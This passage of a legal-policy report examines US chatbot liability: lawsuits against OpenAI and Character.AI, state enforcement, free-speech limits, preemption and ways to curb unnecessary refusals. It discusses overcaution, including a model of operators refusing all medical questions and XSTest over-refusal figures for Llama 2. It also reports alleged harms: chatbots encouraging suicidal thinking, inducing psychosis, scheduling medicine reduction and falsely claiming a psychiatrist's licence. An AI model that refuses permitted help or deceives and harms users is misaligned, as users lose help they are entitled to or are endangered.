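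The dates of messages can help separate a chatbot's effects from other causes of harm. If a user had never mentioned a conspiracy until the chatbot suggested one, and stopped sleeping a week later, the sequence supports a claim. If he had described the same conspiracy to his doctor a year earlier, the chatbot may have worsened an existing illness. A court could then limit damages to the additional harm. Experts would need the conversations from before and after the harmful exchange, medical records, and accounts from people who knew him.

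Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing OpenAI, describes three cases in which the harm allegedly developed over months. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him over three months that life was suffering. His lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If true, these claims weaken the usual alternative explanations, but they do not alone prove that the chatbot caused his death. The other two claimants, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. Both are recovering and can testify about what they believed and when, but Habib's family cannot give that testimony for him.

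When an operator fails to give a crisis referral and the user dies, the family may be unable to prove that the failure caused the death. Suppose an operator fails to refer 100 users who later die, and referrals would have saved ten of them. Each family can show only a 10% chance that a referral would have saved their relative, while a court normally requires more than 50%. All 100 families could lose, even though the operator's failures led to ten deaths.

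Public penalties avoid this problem, because a prosecutor needs to prove the violation but not what would have happened without it. A legislature could also let families recover partial damages for a lost chance of survival, as some American states do in medical malpractice cases.

### Particular exchanges and product design

Some lawsuits depend on what a chatbot told somebody in one conversation. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, over a character called Emilie. According to Dechert, the state alleges that Emilie claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a false licence number when asked about a Pennsylvania licence. The state is seeking an injunction under its Medical Practice Act. The alleged violation is complete once the chatbot makes the false claim, so Pennsylvania doesn't have to prove that anyone became ill. The complaint alleges that Emilie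 had more than 45,000 interactions with users, but that figure doesn't measure how often she claimed a licence.

The family of Bowen Wan, who died after reducing her epilepsy medicine, also relies heavily on particular exchanges, including the schedule that ChatGPT allegedly wrote for her. Unlike Pennsylvania, the family must prove that those exchanges contributed to her death.

Most of the other cases focus on design. Tech Justice Law's complaints allege that ChatGPT's design exploited users' vulnerabilities to make them dependent on it. Individual messages are important evidence in such cases, but the alleged wrong is the company's decision to release a product that behaves this way. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's similar case against Character.AI, which alleges that the app encourages emotional attachment, that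 its age checks and filters are easy to bypass, and that the company misled parents and children.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. The states rely on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). On this theory, the states can use harmful conversations as evidence that the company's public statements were false, and they do not need a statute about chatbots.

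Claims about a system's design suit harm that builds up gradually, because the claimant doesn't have to identify one decisive message. But they are more expensive to prove, since the claimant needs experts and the company's internal documents, while a claim about a single false statement may need little more than the transcript.

A growing number of wiretapping lawsuits concern chatbots. The claimants typically argue that a business recorded or analysed their chats without adequate consent. Baker Botts (2026) counted 30 new cases in 2025, up from two in 2021. California's privacy law allows $5,000 per violation, five times SB 243's minimum, so an operator that shows every required AI notice could still owe a large sum for recording chats.

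### Rulings and settlements

The most important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims for product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices to proceed, according to AI Standard of Care's *Companion Chatbots*. The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

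The judge treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app itself, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Weak age checks are easily described as defects in the app, but a single sentence from a character is harder to describe that way, so claimants have a reason to present harmful replies as evidence of bad design. The judge had to assume at that stage that the mother's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death.

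Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, before a jury could decide either question. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. Mills overstates the effect of these settlements, a €5 million privacy fine in Italy and a complaint to the FTC by arguing that they establish "concrete legal liability". Companies often settle without admitting fault, and a complaint is only an accusation. The fine reflects a regulator's finding, but it concerned data protection rather than a death.

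### Arbitration clauses and class actions

Many online services have terms that require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up the right to join a class action. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included such a clause, which new users can opt out of for a short period. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax, the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law generally requires courts to enforce these clauses, even when state rules protect class actions.

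If all 400 users in the earlier example had accepted a valid clause, each would have to bring a separate claim. Even though SB 243 would make the operator pay a successful claimant's legal fees, few people will pursue $1,000 over a missing notice. Lawyers can file thousands of arbitration claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 workers individually, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees. Some companies have since rewritten their terms to process such claims in batches.

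Arbitration clauses don't bind a state attorney general, who never agreed to the terms and can go to court. Minors can often cancel their contracts, though courts disagree about how this affects arbitration. Whether a clause binds the family of a user who died depends on state law and the type of claim.

Even without an arbitration clause, a class action is suitable for enforcing only some duties. The members must share questions important enough for a court to decide together. If one update hid the same notice from every user, they would share such a question, although their injuries may differ. Whether a crisis referral was required depends on what each user wrote, so a court would probably require separate cases. The proposed class action over children's data that Bernard and Hendrix describe has a better chance, because it concerns practices that may have affected many children in the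 same way.

Courts can reduce the cost of separate cases by coordinating them. Many of the private suits against OpenAI in California are now in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. One judge can manage evidence about the model's design for all of them, while each claimant keeps a separate claim and must still prove causation.

### Enforcement so far

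The chatbot statutes have produced very little enforcement. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that only the New York, California and Hawaii laws were in effect by September 2026. The other nine take effect in 2027. New York's governor wrote to tell companies that the state's requirements had taken effect, according to National Law Review, and Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules in August. But nobody appears to have won a penalty or a judgment under any of the 12 laws by 5 December 2026. States have relied on older consumer protection and licensing laws instead.

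Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that even a successful case may produce little money. Its owner sought bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it owed more than $50 million and had received an opening bid of $20 million from Disney. A $20 million judgment for missing notices would equal the whole bid. In an American liquidation, penalties are generally paid only after ordinary creditors have recovered what they are owed.

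States have therefore focused on what happens to the service and its data. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale should protect children and users' privacy. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state investigations had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The attorneys general also worried that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors.

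In November, 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's planned asset sale, with an auction set for 1 December. The assets included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). SB 1119's ban on selling children's chatbot data does not take effect until July 2027. A court order restricting what a buyer may do with the conversations would probably help these users more than a penalty the company can't pay.

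## Chilling effects and free-speech limits

Penalties and damages also affect conversations in which nothing goes wrong. An operator that fears lawsuits over medical advice can improve its chatbot's answers, or it can have the chatbot refuse every medical question, including the many it would have answered well. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of liability leads people or companies to avoid lawful activity. Partly because of this effect, the constitutional right to free speech in the United States limits some of the duties a legislature can impose.

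### Why an operator might refuse

Suppose a chatbot receives one million questions about medicines. A useful answer is worth $2 to the average user because it saves a wait or a phone call. If the chatbot answers at once, one answer in a million contributes to an injury that costs the user $1 million. First asking what other medicines the user takes would prevent nine in ten of these injuries. The operator earns half a cent per answer.

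| | Answer at once | Ask first, then answer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Expected harm to users | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Net benefit to users | $1,000,000 | $1,900,000 | $0 |
| Operator's revenue | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Operator's result if it pays for all harm | −$995,000 | −$95,000 | $0 |

Asking first is by far the best policy for users. But an operator that had to pay for every injury would refuse, because it would pay for all of the harm and receive only 0.25% of the benefit as revenue. The table also understates the harm from refusal. If the users went to a forum instead and its advice injured three in a million of them, they would suffer $3 million of harm, and the operator would pay none of it.

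In practice, operators pay for only some of the harm they cause. If one injured user in 20 recovered damages, careful answers would cost the operator $5,000 and it would break even. Negligence law can also encourage answers, because an operator that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the injuries that remain. If asking about other medicines clearly counted as reasonable care, the operator would ask, answer and keep its $5,000. But it often can't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable. Even a 10% chance of losing all of these cases would mean an expected cost of $10,000, twice its revenue. A vague duty can therefore cause more refusals than a demanding but clear one.

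The example leaves out competition. Users abandon a chatbot that keeps refusing, and the operator loses their other business too. As described earlier, AI companies had dropped nearly all their warnings on medical answers by 2025, which suggests competition was a stronger pressure than liability at the time.

### What companies have done

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. No law required this. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom had signed sixteen days earlier, lets minors use companion chatbots. The company also faced wrongful-death lawsuits, an FTC inquiry, heavy press coverage and a US Senate bill, introduced the day before, that would have banned AI companions for minors. Any of these could have been decisive. The decision was not necessarily overcautious, given what families alleged about the app.

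The effect of law is much clearer in Illinois. After the state restricted AI therapy in August 2025, the mental health app Ash blocked users there but remained available in most other states, a difference that publicity and lawsuits can't easily explain. Some other apps stayed and waited to see how regulators would interpret the law. General-purpose chatbots also remained available, so people who lost access to Ash could still discuss their problems with a service not designed for that purpose.

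A change in a company's written policy may not affect its chatbot. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI published usage policies that barred customers from using its services for tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional. Social media posts and some news reports claimed that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. OpenAI's head of health research replied that the chatbot's behaviour had not changed, and earlier policies had contained similar wording. Such a policy can help the company blame a user or business customer later, but it is poor evidence of a chilling effect.

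XSTest, a test for unnecessary refusals that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, includes 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a computer program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with its standard system instructions and 14% without them. No state had a chatbot safety statute in 2023, so those refusals came from Meta's own choices about training and instructions. Llama 2 is long out of date, and companies have since found alternatives to refusing. In 2025 OpenAI began training its models to judge whether an answer would be safe, rather than whether the question sounded dangerous, so that they could give partial help.

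Researchers could isolate the effect of a statute by sending the same harmless questions from Oregon and neighbouring Idaho before and after Oregon's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If refusals rose only in Oregon, the law would be the likely cause. But a company that applies one policy nationwide would change its answers in both states, and the comparison would miss the effect.

An older internet law, FOSTA, produced unusually clear evidence of a chilling effect. Congress passed the law in March 2018, increasing websites' liability for ads connected with prostitution and sex trafficking. Within days, the classified-ads site Craigslist closed its American personals section, saying the law put its other services at risk. Most people who used the section to look for a date had nothing to do with trafficking. Craigslist earned little from these ads, and a company that runs a general-purpose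 chatbot is in a similar position if medical questions bring it many risks and little revenue.

### Predictions about AB 1064 and S7263

Governor Newsom's stated reason for vetoing AB 1064, a bill restricting companion chatbots "foreseeably capable" of harming children, was its possible chilling effect. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), he supported the bill's aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the chatbots. He argued that adolescents must learn to use AI safely, and that a ban would not prepare them for a world where AI is everywhere.

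A coalition led by the trade association CCIA had made the argument in more detail. It said that weight-loss tips might help one teenager and encourage another's eating disorder, and that a chatbot would have no information about the disorder unless the teenager mentioned it. It argued that an operator could comply only by excluding everyone under 18, since almost any general-purpose model could foreseeably give such tips.

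This argument is sound for chatbots that the bill covered, but operators could probably have offered children a version without the features that define a companion chatbot. The California Legislature's analysis describes a companion chatbot as one that remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Removing those features would have been a loss to some children, but not a total ban. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told Axios, in *California's next AI chatbots fight*, that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other beneficial uses. Sixteen days after the veto, Character.AI announced that it would exclude minors from open-ended chats anyway.

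Opponents of the original version of New York's S7263, which would have banned "substantive" professional advice, were most worried about small operators. ACT \| The App Association, a trade group that has received much of its funding from Apple, argued that a start-up with thin margins and few lawyers would remove features sooner than a large company. It said such a start-up might stop answering questions like which symptoms of a child's rash need urgent care or what a clause in a lease means. Answers to these questions are useful and fall near the boundary of professional advice. But nobody could test the prediction about small firms, because the bill never became law.

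### Notices and warnings

The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally prevents the government from making people express its messages. Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in commercial speech, such as advertising, if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome.

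Four states' warning laws for social media are testing how far this exception extends. Colorado's law requires platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state to inform users under 18 about the effects of social media on the developing brain and on young people's health. A platform can comply by showing a notice after an hour's use in a day, or between 10 pm and 6 am, and repeating it at least every 30 minutes. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, and each consumer counts separately, so omitting the notice for 1,000 children could cost up to $20 million.

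NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), by Judge William Martínez, blocked the warning requirement while the case continues. According to Colorado Public Radio's *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025), Martínez found that the warnings concerned matters of "significant social, political, and scientific concern" and so were not merely commercial speech. Platforms could choose their own wording, but the law still forced them to speak. He thought the requirement was likely to fail strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, though he accepted that informing young people was a compelling interest.

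Colorado has appealed to the Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals. The state describes the warnings as "factual, research-based information", according to MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). In a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups told the court that the warnings are "neither factual nor uncontroversial".

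The other cases are at earlier stages:

- **Minnesota:** The warnings were due on 1 July 2026, but MPR News (2026) found none on the sites it checked that morning, and the attorney general was not yet enforcing the law. NetChoice (2026) complains that the state has already issued two very different sets of warnings and can change them without public comment. In August the attorney general argued that there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech", according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026).
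- **New York:** NetChoice sued on 13 November 2026, as Foster (2026) announced in *NetChoice Sues New York*. It relies on the Colorado injunction, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.
- **California:** Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports a similar challenge there.

None of these cases casts much doubt on a notice that a chatbot is not human. The notice states a plain fact about the product, whereas scientists disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. A challenger could still argue that a notice inside a private conversation isn't part of commercial speech, or that repeating it every hour is unduly burdensome. SB 243's warning that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors is more vulnerable because it expresses a judgement, and a reminder to take a break is more vulnerable because it gives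 advice.

Crisis referrals raise a different problem because they direct people to someone else's service. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics tell clients about free or low-cost abortions from the state. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice concerned services the clinics did not provide. But a crisis line is far less controversial than abortion, and a state has a strong interest in telling a suicidal person where to call.

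Some system-level duties face the same objection. Martínez relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court found that California probably could not require online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. SB 1119's risk assessments could face a similar challenge. California could reply that the assessments concern how a company's own product behaves, not its opinion of what other people publish.

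### Restrictions on advice

Courts generally treat a restriction on speech as more serious than a requirement to give a factual notice. The most important recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. State law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support a minor who was exploring an identity or undergoing gender transition. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, and upheld it under a very lenient test.

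On 31 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the law, as applied to Chiles's talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts had not applied sufficiently rigorous scrutiny. It said that calling speech a treatment did not turn it into conduct. The Court sent the case back without striking down the law, although according to SCOTUSblog it strongly hinted that the law would fail. The ruling does not protect physical techniques such as electric shocks, which Chiles did not defend.

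The Court distinguished several other kinds of law:

- **Factual disclosures:** A state can still require professionals to give uncontroversial facts in commercial speech.
- **Informed consent:** These laws regulate speech only in connection with a physical procedure, which would be an assault without the patient's consent.
- **Malpractice:** The claimant must prove an injury caused by a breach of duty, which leaves some room for protected speech. Colorado could punish a counsellor without proof that anyone was harmed.
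- **Licensing:** These laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications and not with the professional's opinions.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law that restricted speech by subject but not by viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states must be able to forbid substandard treatment even when it consists of words. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* predicts many challenges to limits on what professionals can tell clients.

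*Chiles* concerns a licensed human speaker, and the Court did not discuss AI, so the decision does not give chatbots a right to practise medicine. Illinois's therapy law is easier to defend than Colorado's because it regulates who may provide therapy, regardless of the therapist's opinions. The original S7263 was also viewpoint-neutral, so it would have raised a question close to the one Kagan left open. A federal appeals court applied intermediate scrutiny to New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice in a 2025 case about a charity that wanted people without law degrees to advise debtors. *Chiles* may lead other courts to review such laws more strictly.

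The ruling matters more for how legislators write a duty. Suppose a statute forbade chatbots from telling users to stop a prescribed medicine but let them recommend continuing it. A company could argue that the state had favoured one side of a medical debate. A statute that required chatbots to ask the same questions before either recommendation would be neutral, and it would be safer for patients because continuing a medicine can also be dangerous.

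Even a ban on encouraging suicide can violate free-speech rights. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. In 2014 the state's supreme court held that Minnesota could punish him for assisting a suicide but not for "encouraging" or "advising" it. California's SB 1119 requires measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. The state has a stronger interest in protecting children than in controlling what one adult says to another, but a company could still cite the Minnesota case to challenge the requirement.

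### Liability for a harmful reply

A lawsuit after an injury restricts speech less directly than a ban, and free-speech law has never protected every harmful statement. People can sue for defamation and fraud, for example, but courts have often refused to hold publishers liable for careless statements. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly because such a duty would discourage publishing.

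In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the mother's claims because they would punish speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She thought the defendants had not explained why words put together by a language model should count as speech. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the First Amendment might not protect a decision that a company had left to an AI system, since no human would have chosen the message.

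Conway left open whether chatbot output can be speech, and the case settled before she or an appeals court answered the question. Other judges can disagree with her ruling. She also accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right may matter more in the long run than whether chatbot output is speech, because a ban on medical answers restricts what patients can read even if no human wrote the answers.

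Even if another court decides that chatbot replies are speech, many claims could still succeed. A claim about weak age checks doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. A claim about a dangerous dose does depend on the chatbot's words, but the claimant has to prove an injury, as in the malpractice cases that *Chiles* distinguished. The comparison with the mushroom book is also imperfect, since the publisher knew nothing about its readers, while a chatbot answers one person who may have just mentioned taking warfarin. Claims based on a chatbot's opinions and claims for fixed damages without proof of harm are most at risk.

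### Whether federal law overrides state duties

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. No federal statute preempted state AI laws in general as of 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Trump administration had tried other methods:

- An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.
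- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law such as Colorado's AI Act is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and an agency's policy statement is a legal opinion that courts can reject. These measures can still discourage legislators. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. But *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that six months after the order, states were passing more AI laws, though narrower ones than before, including rules on chatbots and children.

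Congress may eventually act. A House draft in June would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The main bill now is the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for minors, and laws that apply to everyone, such as negligence. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

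A duty on an operator to show a notice or ask a question would probably survive either version of the FRONTIER Act. System-level duties are at greater risk because they include audits and risk reports. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the exceptions would hold if courts read "developer" broadly, which matters for a company such as OpenAI that both develops a model and operates a chatbot. Legislators can reduce this risk by tying each duty to offering a service to users rather than to training a model.

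Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, blocks many state claims against websites over what their users post. It probably doesn't protect a company from claims over its chatbot's replies, because the company's system generates them, but appeals courts have not settled this.

### Reducing unnecessary refusals

Most ways of making operators less cautious reduce what they pay when somebody is hurt, so injured users bear much of the cost.

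A safe harbour protects an operator that has taken specified steps. In the earlier example, a law protecting services that ask about other medicines would cut the operator's expected damages for careful answers from $100,000 to nothing, so the operator would ask and then answer. The one user injured in every ten million answers would receive no compensation. Utah has a version for mental health chatbots, which gives companies a defence against accusations of unlicensed practice if they follow a detailed safety policy and file it with the state. The required steps could become outdated while companies keep their protection. Legislators could limit this risk by letting the protection expire every two years, or by denying it to an operator that knew its precautions were failing.

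Knowledge requirements make an operator liable only for what it knew. The constitutional argument for them comes from *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Court reasoned that under such a law, booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones. But for chatbots, a strict knowledge requirement can reward operators for staying ignorant. Child safety groups told Axios that SB 243's "actual knowledge" standard makes it easier for companies to claim that they don't know who is a minor. A 13-year-old who never states her age may get no protection. Oregon's broader standard, which includes having reason to believe that a user is a minor, leaves fewer such children unprotected.

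A cap on damages may not stop refusals. With a cap of $250,000 per injury, careful answers in the example would still cost the operator $25,000 in expected damages, five times its revenue, and the injured user would lose $750,000 of compensation. In medicine, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that laws limiting malpractice liability reduced hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9% without noticeably worse results. Later research found no such saving in Texas after the state adopted a cap in 2003, and Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after several states capped damages. Caps are much easier to justify on statutory damages for missing notices, because most claimants in those cases have lost little.

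Size thresholds address the complaint about small operators. SB 1119, for example, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from audits until 2032. But a small company can cause serious harm and is less likely to be able to pay for it. Character.AI, whose owner sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026, would probably have fallen below that threshold. Exemptions should therefore cover expensive paperwork but not duties to the person in the conversation, such as showing a notice or a crisis line, which costs a start-up very little.

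A duty to refer users to help instead of refusing to answer would preserve injured users' right to compensation. Suppose somebody taking warfarin asks a chatbot at 2 am what to take for a headache. Answering "I can't help with medical questions" protects only the operator. Under a duty to refer, the chatbot would have to warn that ibuprofen can cause bleeding in people who take warfarin, suggest calling a pharmacist or an advice line, and explain that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care. The statute should also specify that giving this information does not by itself make the operator liable for the user's treatment. Otherwise, refusing to answer would still be the safest course for the operator. Even with this duty, the user has to wait for advice and may not find anyone to call.

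Making operators liable for unjustified refusals would correct the imbalance most directly, but it would be very difficult to apply. American law seldom requires anyone to help a stranger. A user would have to prove what the chatbot would have said and that it would have helped, and most refusals delay the user by only a few minutes. If chatbot output is speech, a general duty to answer would compel speech. Such a duty might also increase injuries, because an operator that could be sued for either answering or refusing could answer questions it should have refused.

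A narrow rule would be more practical. Doctors can generally end a relationship with a patient, but they may be liable for abandonment if they do so during treatment without giving the patient a reasonable chance to find someone else. Similarly, a chatbot that has guided a user halfway through a plan to reduce a medicine shouldn't be able to refuse to discuss medical topics once the user has a seizure. The operator should then have to ensure that the chatbot tells the user to get emergency help, warns against changing the dose again without a doctor, and provides a summary of the plan to show the doctor.
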